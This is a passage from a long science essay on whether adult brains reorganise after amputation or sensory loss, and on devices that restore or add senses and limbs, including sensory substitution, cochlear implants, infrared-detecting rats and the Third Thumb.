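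Each of the three was scanned twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. One returned after a year and a half and another after five years. In the scanner, a flashing sign cued them to tap one finger, purse their lips or curl their toes about once a second. After the operation, they did the same with their phantom fingers. They were attempting these movements, not just imagining them, because the muscles in the stump contracted and the touch and motor areas were more active than during imagined movements. Sixteen people with both arms did the same tasks over six months to show how much such brain maps vary without an amputation.

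To find out whether the hand area had moved, the team divided the main strip of touch cortex in the scans into 49 numbered segments and calculated an average position, weighting each segment's number by the activity there. Over six months, the average position for the hand and for each finger shifted no more in the amputees than in the comparison group. The team also compared the fine pattern of activity for each finger before and after surgery. At six months, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.91, within the usual range.

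The most demanding test used a program much like the decoder in a BCI. The researchers trained it to tell pairs of fingers apart using scans made before the amputation, then tested it on the phantom fingers. Guessing would have been right half the time. The program was right about 90% of the time for the first patient after a year and a half, 67% for the second after five years, and 89% for the third after six months. The brain area for the lips showed no sign of spreading into the hand area, even after five years. The same was true of a separate group of 26 amputees who had lost a hand or arm an average of more than 23 years earlier.

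Three cases can show that losing an arm does not always cause a large reorganisation, but they can't show how often it does. The team had also turned away some people who had no control of the hand. All three participants could move their fingers before the operation and had vivid phantom hands afterwards. A person whose arm had been useless for years might have a different map.

A study this small could also miss small changes. In two of the three patients, the finger patterns were less distinct at the last scan than before surgery. Schone and colleagues think the long gaps between scans could explain this, since results vary from one scanning session to the next. But they had no comparison scans beyond six months, so they could not check this for the patient scanned after five years. That patient also had poor control of the fingers before surgery.

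Schone and colleagues also did not exactly repeat the monkey experiments, which measured responses to touch. A phantom hand cannot be touched, so the patients tried to move it, and their attempts may have activated the map from within the brain. From this, Schone and colleagues conclude that the touch cortex maintains a model of the body that does not depend on signals from the skin. For these patients, the results rule out the strong version of the older account, in which the lips take over the hand's territory and the hand disappears from it, but they cannot rule out a faint new response to the face alongside the old map.

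### Makin and Krakauer's alternative

Tamar Makin, who led the amputee study, and the neurologist John Krakauer had already re-examined ten classic cases and argued in 2023 that researchers throughout the field were making the same mistake. *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), a summary from Makin's own institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, describes the recoveries in such cases as real and drawing on "latent capacities" present since birth.

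Part of their explanation is that the supposedly new inputs already existed. If the middle finger stops sending signals, inhibition eases and its patch of cortex responds more strongly to the weak signals it already received from the neighbouring fingers. This accounts for the immediate changes in Merzenich's monkeys, which happened too quickly for new fibres to grow. Later practice can strengthen these inputs and make them more precise. Makin and Krakauer give an example from mice. After a small stroke destroyed one whisker's cluster of cells in the touch cortex, no new cells in the neighbouring clusters began responding to that whisker. But when researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to use that one, the neighbouring cells that already responded to it did so more strongly.

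Makin and Krakauer call the usual maps "winner-takes-all" because they label each spot by its strongest response, which hides these weaker inputs. In one experiment, researchers anaesthetised volunteers' index fingers and mapped the touch cortex using the other four fingers. The thumb and middle finger seemed to have taken over the index finger's area. But the same apparent takeover showed up in scans from before the injection when the researchers left the index finger out of the comparison. Without the index finger, the map labelled each spot in that area by the finger that produced the next-strongest response.

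They also argue that an area which responds to a new sense keeps doing the same kind of work. Their best example comes from a breed of white cat that is often born deaf. In 2010, Stephen Lomber and colleagues gave three deaf and three hearing cats a long series of visual tests. The deaf cats were better at only two things, locating objects at the far edge of their vision and detecting motion. The researchers then temporarily switched off small areas of the auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference, but cooling an area that normally locates sounds brought the deaf cats' edge vision down to the level of the hearing cats. Cooling another area did the same to their motion detection. These two areas had continued to deal with location and movement, using sight instead of sound.

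A second experiment tested whether auditory cortex could replace visual cortex. In three cats deafened at eight days old, cooling another sound-locating area almost eliminated their ability to turn towards things they saw on the opposite side, but it had no such effect in hearing cats. Cooling one visual area eliminated the ability in both groups, so the auditory area still depended on visual cortex to process the image first. Even the hearing cats had a few cells in the auditory area that responded to sight. When researchers gave deaf adult cats cochlear implants, one of the areas that had been helping with vision responded to sound about as well as it did in hearing cats.

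I think the cat experiments support a weaker conclusion than the one Makin and Krakauer draw. Hearing cats could do a visual task without a brain area that had become almost indispensable to deaf cats doing the same task. That is a large change in what the area does for the animal, even if it still performs the same calculation and had weak visual inputs from the start.

Makin and Krakauer extend the argument to strokes. Some children who lose the usual language areas in the left hemisphere around birth still learn to speak normally, using the matching areas on the right. Those areas are active during language in ordinary people too, so they have not learned an unrelated job. Most babies who have such strokes are left with lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if young cortex could learn any job. Adult monkeys with small strokes in the motor cortex regained their dexterity whether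 or not the brain's map of the hand grew. Monkeys that were trained recovered in three to four weeks and the map expanded, while those that were not took about two months and the map of the fingers shrank.

### Replies from the defenders

Xiao and colleagues accept that Makin and Krakauer's three conditions are reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, and that nobody has conclusively shown a new computation in the visual cortex of blind people. But they object that strengthening existing inputs does not seem enough to explain responses that depend on the difficulty of a sum or the grammar of a sentence. A weak signal from the ears might already reach everyone's visual cortex, but that would not explain why the area responds more to harder grammar. Makin and Krakauer reply that such tasks differ in too many ways at once. A harder sentence also demands more attention and memory, so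 the response might have little to do with grammar itself.

Makin and Krakauer's case is also weaker for the very young. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes an experiment in which researchers removed both eyes from opossums four days after birth. When the animals were adults, the cells in what would have been the primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both. This is hard to call a slight strengthening of inputs that a normal animal also has, although the experiment did not show that the opossums used these responses. Schone and colleagues draw their conclusions about adults, and they acknowledge that other researchers have found remapping in children who lack a hand.

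Some defenders argue that both sides can be right about amputees, because an old map can persist while new responses develop around it. The clearest recent support comes from the motor cortex. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* (2026) reports on two amputees whose motor maps of the stump were enlarged. After a course of magnetic stimulation, the maps became more even between the hemispheres and the phantom pain declined. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* (2026), a review of seven studies, also links successful treatment to changes in the touch and motor cortex. But a treatment could relieve pain and alter the map without one causing the other. In addition, the two-patient study measured the map of the stump, and its design could not show whether the map of the missing hand had survived.

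Brain areas may also shift when surgery changes what a muscle does. In some paralysed people who can still bend the elbow, surgeons move a tendon so that one of the elbow muscles closes the hand instead. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* (2018) found that the muscle's area in the motor cortex moved towards the hand area over the months in which patients learned the new grip. The study was very small and presents the shift only as an indication. If the shift is real, it would show that an adult's motor map can adjust to a changed body, though the muscle's area moved only within cortex that already controls the arm and hand.

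Defenders of cortical reorganization can also point to the therapy it has encouraged. For most of the twentieth century, according to *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014), neurologists thought the adult nervous system was fixed and that patients could not improve much long after an injury. Yet monkeys that had stopped using an arm because it had no feeling could use it again with the right training. Belief in a changeable cortex encouraged doctors to offer intensive therapy years after a stroke. Makin and Krakauer also favour intensive training, but they would use it to strengthen the surviving pathways rather than to get another brain area to take over.

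*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* (2024) takes a middle position that emphasises skill. Blind children learn different things from the beginning, such as recognising a parent by footsteps instead of by face. Their visual cortex may develop as it does not only because it receives no light, but also because of what they learn to do. Sighted children also develop specialised brain areas for skills such as reading, for which evolution cannot have prepared them. On this view, blindness is an extreme case of how any childhood shapes the brain, which would make it less encouraging for adults who want to add a new faculty.

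The evidence now favours Makin and Krakauer's view of adult amputees, but the question is still open for people born blind. The answer depends on whether their visual cortex processes language or only becomes more active when language is difficult.

### What a stable map means for implants

A stable map helps anyone who wants to replace a lost limb, because the commands for the missing hand are still in the hand area, where an implant could read them to control a robotic hand. If the face had taken over that area, the implant would have to read the commands from elsewhere, or the cortex would have to change back first. Researchers have used activity from phantom movements to identify a range of hand gestures, and Schone and colleagues expect the map to remain useful to BCIs in the long term.

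The same applies to sensation. In one man paralysed by a spinal injury, researchers placed electrodes in the hand area of the touch cortex, which had been receiving little or no input from his hand. Small currents there produced feelings only in the hand, and different electrodes produced feelings in different parts of the hand. When an amputee receives a hand transplant, touching the new hand activates the old hand area in much the same way as touching a hand does in other people.

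This stability is less helpful for augmentation, because an amputee's hand area may not be free for a new sense, such as infrared vision. Electrical current delivered there would probably feel like something touching the missing hand. The person might learn what each touch meant, as a Braille reader learns what the dots mean, so the device could be useful without the area changing its function.

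## Devices that replace a lost sense or add a new one

Braille lets blind people read text by touch. In the 1960s, the American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita set out to convey camera images by touch as well. This approach, called sensory substitution, delivers the information of one sense through another. It usually needs no surgery, and researchers can give the same device to blind and sighted adults, so it is convenient for testing how well an adult brain handles signals that arrive by an unfamiliar route.

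### Pictures on the back

Bach-y-Rita's team built 400 vibrating tips into the back of a dental chair, in 20 rows of 20. Each tip matched one small part of a television camera's picture and vibrated against the sitter's skin when that part was bright. A white cup in front of the camera produced a cup-shaped patch of vibration. The sitter could turn the camera with two wheels and zoom in with a lever.

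In *Seeing with the skin* (1970), White, Saunders and colleagues tested 30 blind people and more than 50 sighted ones. At first the camera stayed still and nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. After 60 attempts to tell circles, squares and triangles apart, their accuracy was still close to chance. When the researchers let them sweep the camera across the shapes and corrected their mistakes, they soon got every answer right within about a second.

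Seven people blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair and practised on about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by the fifth time they often needed less than ten seconds. They could also describe how several objects stood on a table, even when one partly hid another. Details inside an outline were harder to recognize. Bach-y-Rita and Collins wrote in an early summary that blind people learned to identify photographs of faces within a few hours, but White and colleagues found that some people could make out facial features only many hours after they had mastered outlines.

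The team also compared the chair with a screen. Six blind people felt a picture of a slanted checkerboard on their backs, while six sighted people looked at a similar 400-point picture on a screen. The sighted group correctly judged which edge was further away 97% of the time, taking 2.8 seconds on average. The blind group was right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds. White and colleagues attributed much of the delay to the clumsy wheels, and thought the coarse picture limited people more than their skin did. But the picture was equally coarse for both groups, so coarseness alone doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. Either some information was lost on the way through the back, or the sighted group benefited from a lifetime's practice with perspective.

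Controlling the camera sped up learning and also changed what people described. They reported feelings on their backs while the camera was still, but objects in front of them once they moved it themselves. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, which reproduces parts of the team's 1969 paper, includes the same observation about six trained blind people.

When you turn your head to the left, everything you see slides to the right, but the room seems to stay still because the shift matches your movement. White and colleagues suggest that a similar match, between the hand's movement on the wheel and the pattern on the back, leads people to place the source of the pattern outside their bodies. Moving the camera also shifts each edge onto new patches of skin, and a change is easier to notice than a steady buzz. Experienced users could, however, tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones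 with the camera still.

### The tongue and the ear

The BrainPort is a portable successor to the device built into a dental chair. It has a camera mounted on sunglasses and a plate of about 400 electrodes, 26 millimetres across, which the user holds on the tongue. Users feel the picture as a pattern of bubbles. *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind*, a 2021 review, reports that blind people have used tongue displays to recognise letters and get through an obstacle course.

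Like moving the camera, moving the tongue can help people recognise shapes. Pamir, Canoluk and colleagues (2020), in *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck*, found that blind and sighted people recognised letters presented on the tongue best when they could trace each one with the tip. When they had to keep the tongue still, they mixed up letters with similar lower halves, because the lower half lay on the tip and the upper half lay further back, where the tongue picks up much less detail. Sighted people similarly move their eyes because only the centre of the retina gives sharp vision.

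The vOICe (the capitals stand for "Oh, I see") turns a picture into a "soundscape" instead. It scans the picture from left to right, shifting the sound from one ear towards the other. Higher parts of the picture have a higher pitch, and brighter parts are louder, so a bright line that slopes upwards to the right becomes a rising note. In principle the sound can carry 25,344 pixels, over 60 times as many as the chair. As with the chair, it helps if users control the camera. *Length and orientation constancy learning in 2-dimensions with auditory sensory substitution* stresses the importance of self-initiated movement in learning to judge lengths and angles from soundscapes.

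### How much of a picture survives

If a camera covers 40 degrees of the scene horizontally and the device divides its picture among 20 columns of points, each point covers 2 degrees. A face two metres away is about 4 degrees wide and 6 degrees high, so it gets two columns and three rows. Those six points can show that something pale is there, but not that it is a face. If the user zooms in until the picture is only 7 degrees across, the face covers about 12 points by 18. That is enough to show dark patches where the eyes and mouth are, but the user can no longer see the rest of the scene.

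A capital E on an eye chart needs at least five rows of points, three for its bars and two for the gaps between them. Someone with normal (20/20) vision can make out bars one sixtieth of a degree thick. The World Health Organization classes people as blind if their vision is less sharp than 20/400, which corresponds to bars a third of a degree thick, or if their field of view is narrower than 10 degrees. A square picture of 400 points has 20 rows. At one row per bar, a picture with 20/400 sharpness covers less than 7 degrees. Widening it to 10 degrees makes each row cover half a degree, which reduces the sharpness to 20/600. A single still picture of 400 points therefore cannot meet both thresholds at once. Users can see more by sweeping the camera around and piecing the views together, but this takes time.

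The vOICe conveys more pixels and allows better acuity. In *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012) trained nine people who had been blind from birth or soon after. They had a two-hour lesson each week, for an average of 73 hours. They then listened to pictures of the letter E and indicated which of four ways it was pointing. With a camera that covered 66 degrees, their acuity ranged from 20/200 to 20/600. Five did better than the 20/400 threshold, and all nine did better than the 20/860 that other researchers had measured with an early tongue display of 144 points.

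Some of them could also copy the posture of a person standing a few metres away and walk down crowded corridors without bumping into things. One could recognise facial expressions. But they took about nine seconds on average to judge each E, a single high-contrast letter with only four possible answers. They hadn't been told to hurry and could perhaps have gone faster, but a sighted person recognises a letter at a glance.

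These results are encouraging for people who start training as adults. An adult who gains sight for the first time has missed the critical period for much of ordinary vision, yet adults blind from birth can learn to pick shapes out of a soundscape, probably because they are using hearing, which developed normally. *‘Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods* describes a similar programme that averaged 71 hours.

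### Why few blind people use them every day

*The Functional Performance of the BrainPort V100 Device* (Grant, Spencer and colleagues, 2016) reports the main trial of the BrainPort, in which profoundly blind people had ten hours of training and then used the device at home for a year. The researchers then set out a softball, a mug, a plastic banana and a highlighter pen on a black cloth and asked each participant to touch a particular one. Participants passed if they touched the right object at least half the time, compared with the quarter of the time expected from guessing. Of the 57 people who finished the trial, 91% passed this test and 58% passed a harder one, which required finding a particular sign in a short hallway.

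Another 18 people had dropped out. Counting them as failures lowers the pass rate for objects to 69%, according to *De Novo Classification Request for BrainPort V100*, a review by the US regulator, the FDA. According to the manual, there is little evidence about use beyond an average of 250 to 400 minutes a month, which suggests that typical participants used the device for only about 8 to 13 minutes a day. The FDA cleared it for use with a white cane or guide dog, not as a replacement.

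Slowness is part of the problem. Pamir and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tongue display presented simple shapes for half a second, and people identified them no better than chance. In the studies where people did well, they often had 30 seconds or more. Someone can take that long to identify a mug, but not to avoid a cyclist. The devices also occupy a part of the body that blind people need for other things. A tongue display gets in the way of talking and eating, and soundscapes compete with traffic noise and conversation.

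Price is probably a small barrier to using The vOICe, since the software is free and Striem-Amit and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at about $200. Blind people also have good alternatives. They can quickly find a kerb with a cane, find a mug by touch, and have a phone read a sign aloud. The BrainPort trial had no comparison group using other aids, so it cannot show whether the device helps more than these do.

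### Do users see, or work it out?

Some of what people did in the chair looked like perception. They ducked when a turn of the zoom lever made an object seem to rush at them. Bach-y-Rita, in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, reports that blind people could catch a ball rolling across a table, which leaves little time for reasoning. The grid of tips also had a gap down the middle, at least twice as wide as the normal spacing, yet a stripe crossing it seemed to move smoothly. Someone consciously tracking each tip might have noticed the jump. But people are poor at judging small distances by touch on the back, so perhaps the sitters could not feel the gap.

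O'Regan (2013), in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution*, argues that seeing is a way of interacting with the world. On this view, softness consists in how a sponge gives when you press it, and seeing consists in similar relations, such as how an object looks bigger as you approach it. A blind person with a camera sees to the extent that the device reproduces these relations, whichever nerves carry the signals. O'Regan notes that some users report "something like" a visual sensation within hours or even minutes, which is probably too soon for the cortex to have reorganised. He compares this to writing with a pen, when you feel the roughness of the paper at the pen's tip as soon as you start. Plasticity then makes users better at seeing with the device.

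Critics of this view think that users learn to read a code. The trade magazine MD+DI reported that even the BrainPort's maker has likened it to a Braille display with 400 points that users learn to interpret. In 2008, Kim and Zatorre found that blindfolded people could match soundscapes to pictures better than chance before any training, as long as someone had explained the rules. Haigh, Brown and colleagues found in *How well do you see what you hear?* (2013) that sighted beginners did well above chance when judging letters by sound. People who succeed on their first day by applying a rule are probably working out the answer. With practice this may take less effort, as reading does for a fluent reader, without the sounds ever seeming like sights.

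Brain experiments have not settled whether these devices give blind people visual experience or only touch. After people blind from early in life had trained with a tongue display, magnetic pulses over their visual cortex made their tongues tingle. This suggests that they still experienced touch, though O'Regan cites it to show that the area of cortex does not determine the kind of sensation. In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (2011), Ortiz, Poch and colleagues found instead that activity in the visual cortex during training was associated with blind people's reports of seeing. Electrodes inside the visual cortex can make blind people see spots of light, according to *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), so some visual experience does not require a camera that behaves like an eye.

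O'Regan's theory is hard to test against such cases. No device reproduces everything that eyes can do, so a defender can always blame the device when users fall short of seeing. For augmentation, the amount of attention a device takes matters more. A new sense that users have to decode would take some time away from the thinking it was meant to help.

Learning to use these devices does not seem to depend on having visual cortex left without input by blindness. Lee, Nau and colleagues (2014), in *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently of visual pathway*, gave 46 blind and six sighted people 15 hours of training with the BrainPort. Everyone started at chance level, and all three groups (people blind from around birth, people who went blind later and sighted people) got better at detecting light, locating it and making out stripes. In the 26 people the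 team scanned, the condition of the brain's visual pathways was unrelated to performance. Ordinary skill learning explains these results more easily than cortical reorganisation does.

### Why a few electrodes are enough for speech

Cochlear implants have been far more successful. A healthy inner ear has thousands of hair cells that turn vibration into nerve signals. In many deaf people these cells are missing or damaged, but the hearing nerve still works. Surgeons thread a strip of electrodes, usually 12 to 22, into the cochlea. A processor outside the head splits sound into frequency bands, and each electrode stimulates the nerve fibres that normally carry roughly the pitches in one band. Many users can follow speech without lip-reading, even on the telephone, although music and noisy rooms remain difficult.

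So few electrodes can replace so many cells because speech remains understandable after losing most of its detail. In 1995, Robert Shannon and colleagues removed nearly all the pitch detail from recorded speech, leaving only the rise and fall of loudness in a few broad bands. With practice, people with normal hearing understood almost every word of simple sentences from just four bands. By contrast, an image of a room reduced to a few hundred points loses most of what a person needs to walk through it. The implant also sends its signals up the usual nerve in roughly the usual order, so an adult who has lost their hearing can match the new sounds to words they already know.

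Scientific American's *Super Powers for the Blind and Deaf* reports that children born deaf who get a hearing implant after the age of four are among those most likely to struggle with it, and suggests that other senses have taken over their auditory cortex. The article describes an experiment in which puffs of air on the face and flashes of light produced more activity in the auditory cortex of 13 adults born deaf than in that of 12 hearing adults. When two puffs accompanied a single flash, the deaf participants saw two flashes, but the hearing participants did not. The illusion was strongest in those whose auditory cortex responded most to touch.

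This shows that touch can affect what deaf people see, but not that touch keeps an implant from working. A child who hears nothing for four years also misses the period in which hearing children learn to pick out the sounds of a language, and that alone could explain the poor results. In Lomber's deaf cats, an auditory area that had been helping with vision still responded normally to sound once the animals had implants, which makes a simple takeover by other senses less likely.

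### Rats that find infrared light

The devices described so far restore a sense. In 2013, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues at Duke University gave rats a new one, the ability to detect infrared light. They trained six adult rats to poke their noses into whichever port had a light on. They then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and wired it to electrodes in the part of the touch cortex that serves the whiskers. The electrodes delivered a stronger current as the rat approached an infrared source or turned towards it, so the rat could search by moving its head. At first the rats did not use the signal, but after about 26 days all six were finding the ports that emitted infrared, according to Scientific American's *Brain Implant Could Enhance Our Senses*.

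In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) used four detectors spaced around the rat's head, each connected to its own spot in the cortex. Rats now learned in about four days to choose the right port out of four at least 85% of the time. The device gave them much better information about direction than the earlier rats had, though their brains were no more plastic.

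Six more rats had the electrodes in the visual cortex, and most learned on the first day, but they had already practised the same task with visible lights. Without that practice, rats took about four days with the electrodes in either area. Thomson and colleagues conclude that the two areas learn equally well, but with only three unpractised rats in each group, they could have missed quite a large difference.

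The team tested whether the new sense damaged the old one by training eight rats to judge the width of an opening with their whiskers. Four were also using the infrared device, and the other four did the equivalent task with visible lights. The infrared rats did no worse at judging widths, even after the team trimmed all the whiskers except those served by the stimulated patches of cortex. According to the paper's summary, touch improved in some rats, but the two groups changed by similar amounts, so practice is the simpler explanation.

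Repeated stimulation of the visual cortex, however, made monkeys worse at detecting things they saw. That experiment tested one small part of the visual field, while the rats swept several whiskers across the opening and could have made up for a small local loss. The rat result therefore shows that a new signal can share a sensory area without ruining the original sense, but it doesn't rule out a small loss.

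The rats eventually found infrared sources about as accurately as visible ones. A small lamp triggered by infrared could have given them much the same information. Unlike a lamp, though, the implant left their eyes free, and rats learned to choose the one port with both infrared and visible light over ports with only one. The rats gained a way to detect infrared, but the experiments didn't test whether they could think about it in a new way.

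*Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (2026) describes a newer approach, which uses a material that turns infrared into visible colours. When the researchers placed it under neurons modified to respond to blue light, the neurons responded to infrared. They measured electrical currents in cells, so nobody yet knows whether an animal could see with the material. If it works in an eye, the brain will receive ordinary colour signals, as it does with night-vision goggles, and will have little to adapt to.

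### New pigments and new colours

The retina's cones, the cells that work in bright light, contain different pigments, and colour vision depends on comparing their responses. Mice have two cone pigments and most people have three. UC Santa Barbara's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* describes a 2007 study by Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues of mice with the gene for a human pigment that is sensitive to longer wavelengths. The gene is on the X chromosome, and females have two X chromosomes, so some females had both the mouse and human versions, which gave them three pigments.

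The researchers showed these females three panels, two bluish-green and one orange, and rewarded them with soy milk for choosing the orange one. Live Science reported that the mice needed 10,000 trials to learn this, but then chose correctly 80% of the time. Normal mice were right a third of the time, no better than guessing. Mice have fewer cones than primates and fewer cells to carry the signals to the brain. A researcher quoted in Phillips's *New clues to why we see red* says this partly explains why they do less well than a primate would.

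It is disputed whether the mice with the human pigment saw a new dimension of colour. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* points out that telling two lights apart does not necessarily mean they did. For example, an orange panel would excite the cones with the human pigment more than their neighbours, so it might look speckled to a mouse that saw no new colour. The same doubt applies to adult monkeys that gained a third pigment through gene therapy. The paper also shows how a brain could learn to use the pigment properly. Cones of the same type tend to respond alike to natural scenes, and a computer program sorted them into types from these similarities alone. This shows that the necessary information is available, but not that a mouse's brain uses it.

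In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a laser to stimulate one type of cone almost by itself in five people. Ordinary light cannot do this because the three types absorb overlapping wavelengths. The participants reported seeing a blue-green so intense that they had to dilute it with white light before they could match it to any normal colour. They saw it without any training, so their brains did not have to reorganise first. However, the colour filled only a small patch of their vision and gave them no new information about the world.

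### A belt that points north

Some birds and other animals can sense the Earth's magnetic field. Thomson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which rats learned to use magnetic information delivered to their visual cortex. People can get the same information without surgery. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück in Germany built a belt with an electronic compass and a ring of small vibrators. The vibrator nearest to north buzzes, so the buzz moves around the waist as the wearer turns.

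In a 2005 study by the Osnabrück team, four people wore the belt for six weeks, and two said it changed how they experienced space. This is weak evidence because the wearers knew what the belt was for. The belt gives no more information than a compass, but the wearer gets it all day without looking and can learn almost without effort how each street lies relative to north. Someone who checked a compass at every corner for six weeks might learn the town just as well, but few people would keep doing it.

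## An extra thumb and virtual wings

A belt that points north only gives its wearer information, but an extra limb also has to receive commands. A healthy adult has no spare nerves or muscles to carry those commands, so designers have to take over a signal that the body already produces, such as the pressure of a toe.

### A thumb worked by the toes

The designer Dani Clode created the Third Thumb, a 3D-printed robotic thumb. It straps to the little-finger side of the right palm, opposite the wearer's own thumb. Motors on the wrist move it, and pressure sensors under the big toes control it wirelessly. Pressing with the right toe pulls the Thumb across the palm, and pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers. The harder the wearer presses, the further it moves. The wearer can use it while sitting or standing, but not while walking.

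In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues trained 20 young adults to use the Thumb over five days. They spent about an hour and a half a day in the laboratory and also used the Thumb at home. In the laboratory they used one hand to do tasks that normally take two, such as building a tower of wooden blocks or stirring a cup. A comparison group of 11 people wore a Thumb that did not move and did the same tasks with their five fingers.

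After five days, the trained group could use the Thumb well and had improved at every task. They also got much better at touching the Thumb to a particular fingertip, even when blindfolded, and felt more strongly that the Thumb was part of their body. But the comparison group, working with an ordinary hand, still did better on most of the training tasks, except those in which the Thumb could hold something and leave the fingers free. Kieliba and colleagues conclude that people would need long practice to benefit from the Thumb.

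On the first and last days, participants also kept a running count while they built the tower, adding one for a high tone and subtracting one for a low tone. Counting did not measurably slow the building. This suggests that using the Thumb does not take much attention, but counting made no difference on the first day either, so the result is not evidence that training freed any attention. The test measured how counting affected the use of the Thumb, but not how using the Thumb affected counting, which matters more for augmenting intelligence.

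For *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* (2024), Clode, Dowdall and colleagues took a simplified Thumb to a public science exhibition, where 596 visitors aged 3 to 96 tried it. Only four could not wear or work it. The rest had up to a minute to get used to it and then a minute to move pegs or foam objects into a basket. About 98% moved some, typically taking four seconds each. Young children did worse than older ones, and performance declined with age among adults over about 34.

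Two minutes is far too short for an area of cortex to take on a new function. The visitors already knew how to press with their feet and only had to learn what each press did.

### Blurred fingers

Kieliba and colleagues scanned the trained group's brains before and after the five days. During the scans, participants moved their natural fingers one at a time without wearing the Thumb. After training, the activity patterns for the different fingers of the right hand were slightly more alike. The patterns for the left hand, which had never worn the Thumb, did not change in this way.

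Paulina Kieliba told New Atlas that the team had not expected a change after only five days, because the brain's map of the hand usually stays stable even after an amputation, as Schone and colleagues also found. However, the evidence for the change is not very strong. The comparison group showed no significant blurring, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

It is also unclear whether the blurring is harmful. Trained pianists, who have dexterous hands, also have less distinct finger patterns than other people. In the team's computer simulations, three possible causes each produced the same blurring: the brain making room for a new finger, a general rise in inhibition, and the natural fingers learning to move more independently. A test of whether the natural fingers had become worse at pressing separately was inconclusive.

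The team scanned 12 of the participants again seven to ten days after training ended. The paper describes the blurring by then as "at least partially diminished". The patterns did not differ clearly from those before training or from those just after it. New Atlas reported that the participants' brains had returned to normal, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

The researchers also found no sign that the hand area had begun to respond to the toes, as it might if it were taking over control of the Thumb. The toes' own part of the cortex could presumably keep controlling them while the wearer learned a new use for them.

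### Learning to fly

Wings seem a much bigger change to the body than a sixth finger. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual flying experience changes neural responses to seeing wings*, gave 25 people four half-hour lessons in virtual flight within about a week. Participants wore a headset while cameras tracked markers on their arms and hands. For the first five minutes of each lesson, they could see their wings, which followed their arm movements, and used them to copy poses and bat away balls. In a virtual mirror, they saw themselves as birdlike figures with rust-coloured feathers (Science News, *25 people learned to fly with virtual wings*).

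For the next 25 minutes, participants flew without seeing the wings. Beating the spread wings downward produced lift, and folding them on the way up reduced drag. Each lesson ended with a test in which participants steered through a series of rings. They got through 45% of the rings after the first lesson and 75% after the fourth.

Before and after the course, the researchers scanned participants' brains while they looked at pictures of arms, legs, the lower halves of faces, animal tails, axes, chairs and wings. They focused mainly on a region of visual cortex that responds strongly to pictures of body parts. After the course, this region responded more strongly to wings relative to the other pictures. In the right hemisphere, its pattern of activity for wings had become more like that for arms. While people looked at wings, activity there was also more closely linked to activity in higher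 areas concerned with touch and movement. These changes held equally for ordinary birds' wings and the virtual ones, so participants had not simply become familiar with one particular picture.

Even after training, the pattern for wings was closer to those for tails and tools than to those for limbs, and Xiong and colleagues say they are not suggesting that wings had become part of the brain's usual representation of the body. Yanchao Bi, one of the study's leaders, went further in Science News, saying that participants "began to see the wings as part of their own bodies". The study found no change in the region's links to the primary touch and motor areas for the arm. It also found no sign that the people whose brains changed most improved most at flying, though with only 25 participants it could have missed a link.

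The study also had no untrained comparison group. A week spent thinking about wings might make anyone's brain respond to them differently. Xiong and colleagues argue against such a general effect because the links to the higher areas did not grow stronger when participants watched a video of a virtual flight, but the video showed no wings. A better comparison would be a second group that saw the same wings and flew the same course using a joystick.

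Jane Aspell, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that a brain able to incorporate a wing might also incorporate many other kinds of limb. But the participants moved the wings by moving their own arms, so they could not flap while using their hands for something else. They learned what their arm movements did in a new environment, as swimmers do. The scans measured how their brains responded to pictures.

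### Borrowed control

Someone wearing the Third Thumb gives up the free use of two toes, and participants in the wing study gave up the use of their arms while flying. *Enhancing human bodies with extra robotic arms and fingers* (Dominijanni, Shokur and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem of sending commands to an extra limb, and getting sensations back from it, without making the natural limbs worse the "neural resource allocation problem". The paper argues that wearers who have to limit what they do with their own limbs have substituted one ability for another and have not been augmented.

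The usual solution is to control the device with a part of the body that the task leaves unused. Toes work well for someone sitting at a workbench but not for someone climbing a ladder. Engineers have also used muscles in the forehead, behind the ear, and in the chest and abdomen. In one experiment, four stroke patients used a forehead muscle to control a robotic finger that helped their weak hand to grip, and all four improved from one to three out of five on a test of everyday arm use. Regaining a grip is well worth giving up some control of the eyebrows, but a healthy person can already grip and so has less to gain.

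Controlling extra limbs with muscles that seem to be spare can still interfere with natural movement. Dominijanni and colleagues describe an experiment in which 11 healthy people pointed at targets with their own arms and with robotic limbs controlled by muscles in the torso. They pointed less accurately with their own arms when they also had to use the robotic ones. They seldom moved all four limbs at once, and mostly moved their natural arms before the robotic ones.

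Extra limbs also have to rely on sensation from the natural body. The Third Thumb has no sense of touch, but its wearers can feel how hard they are pressing with the toes that control it. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* reports that people with numbed toes learned to use it more slowly. An implant would not easily solve this, because stimulating the nerves or brain areas for touch has always produced feelings in the natural body. Dominijanni and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to produce them in an extra body part.

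### People born with six fingers

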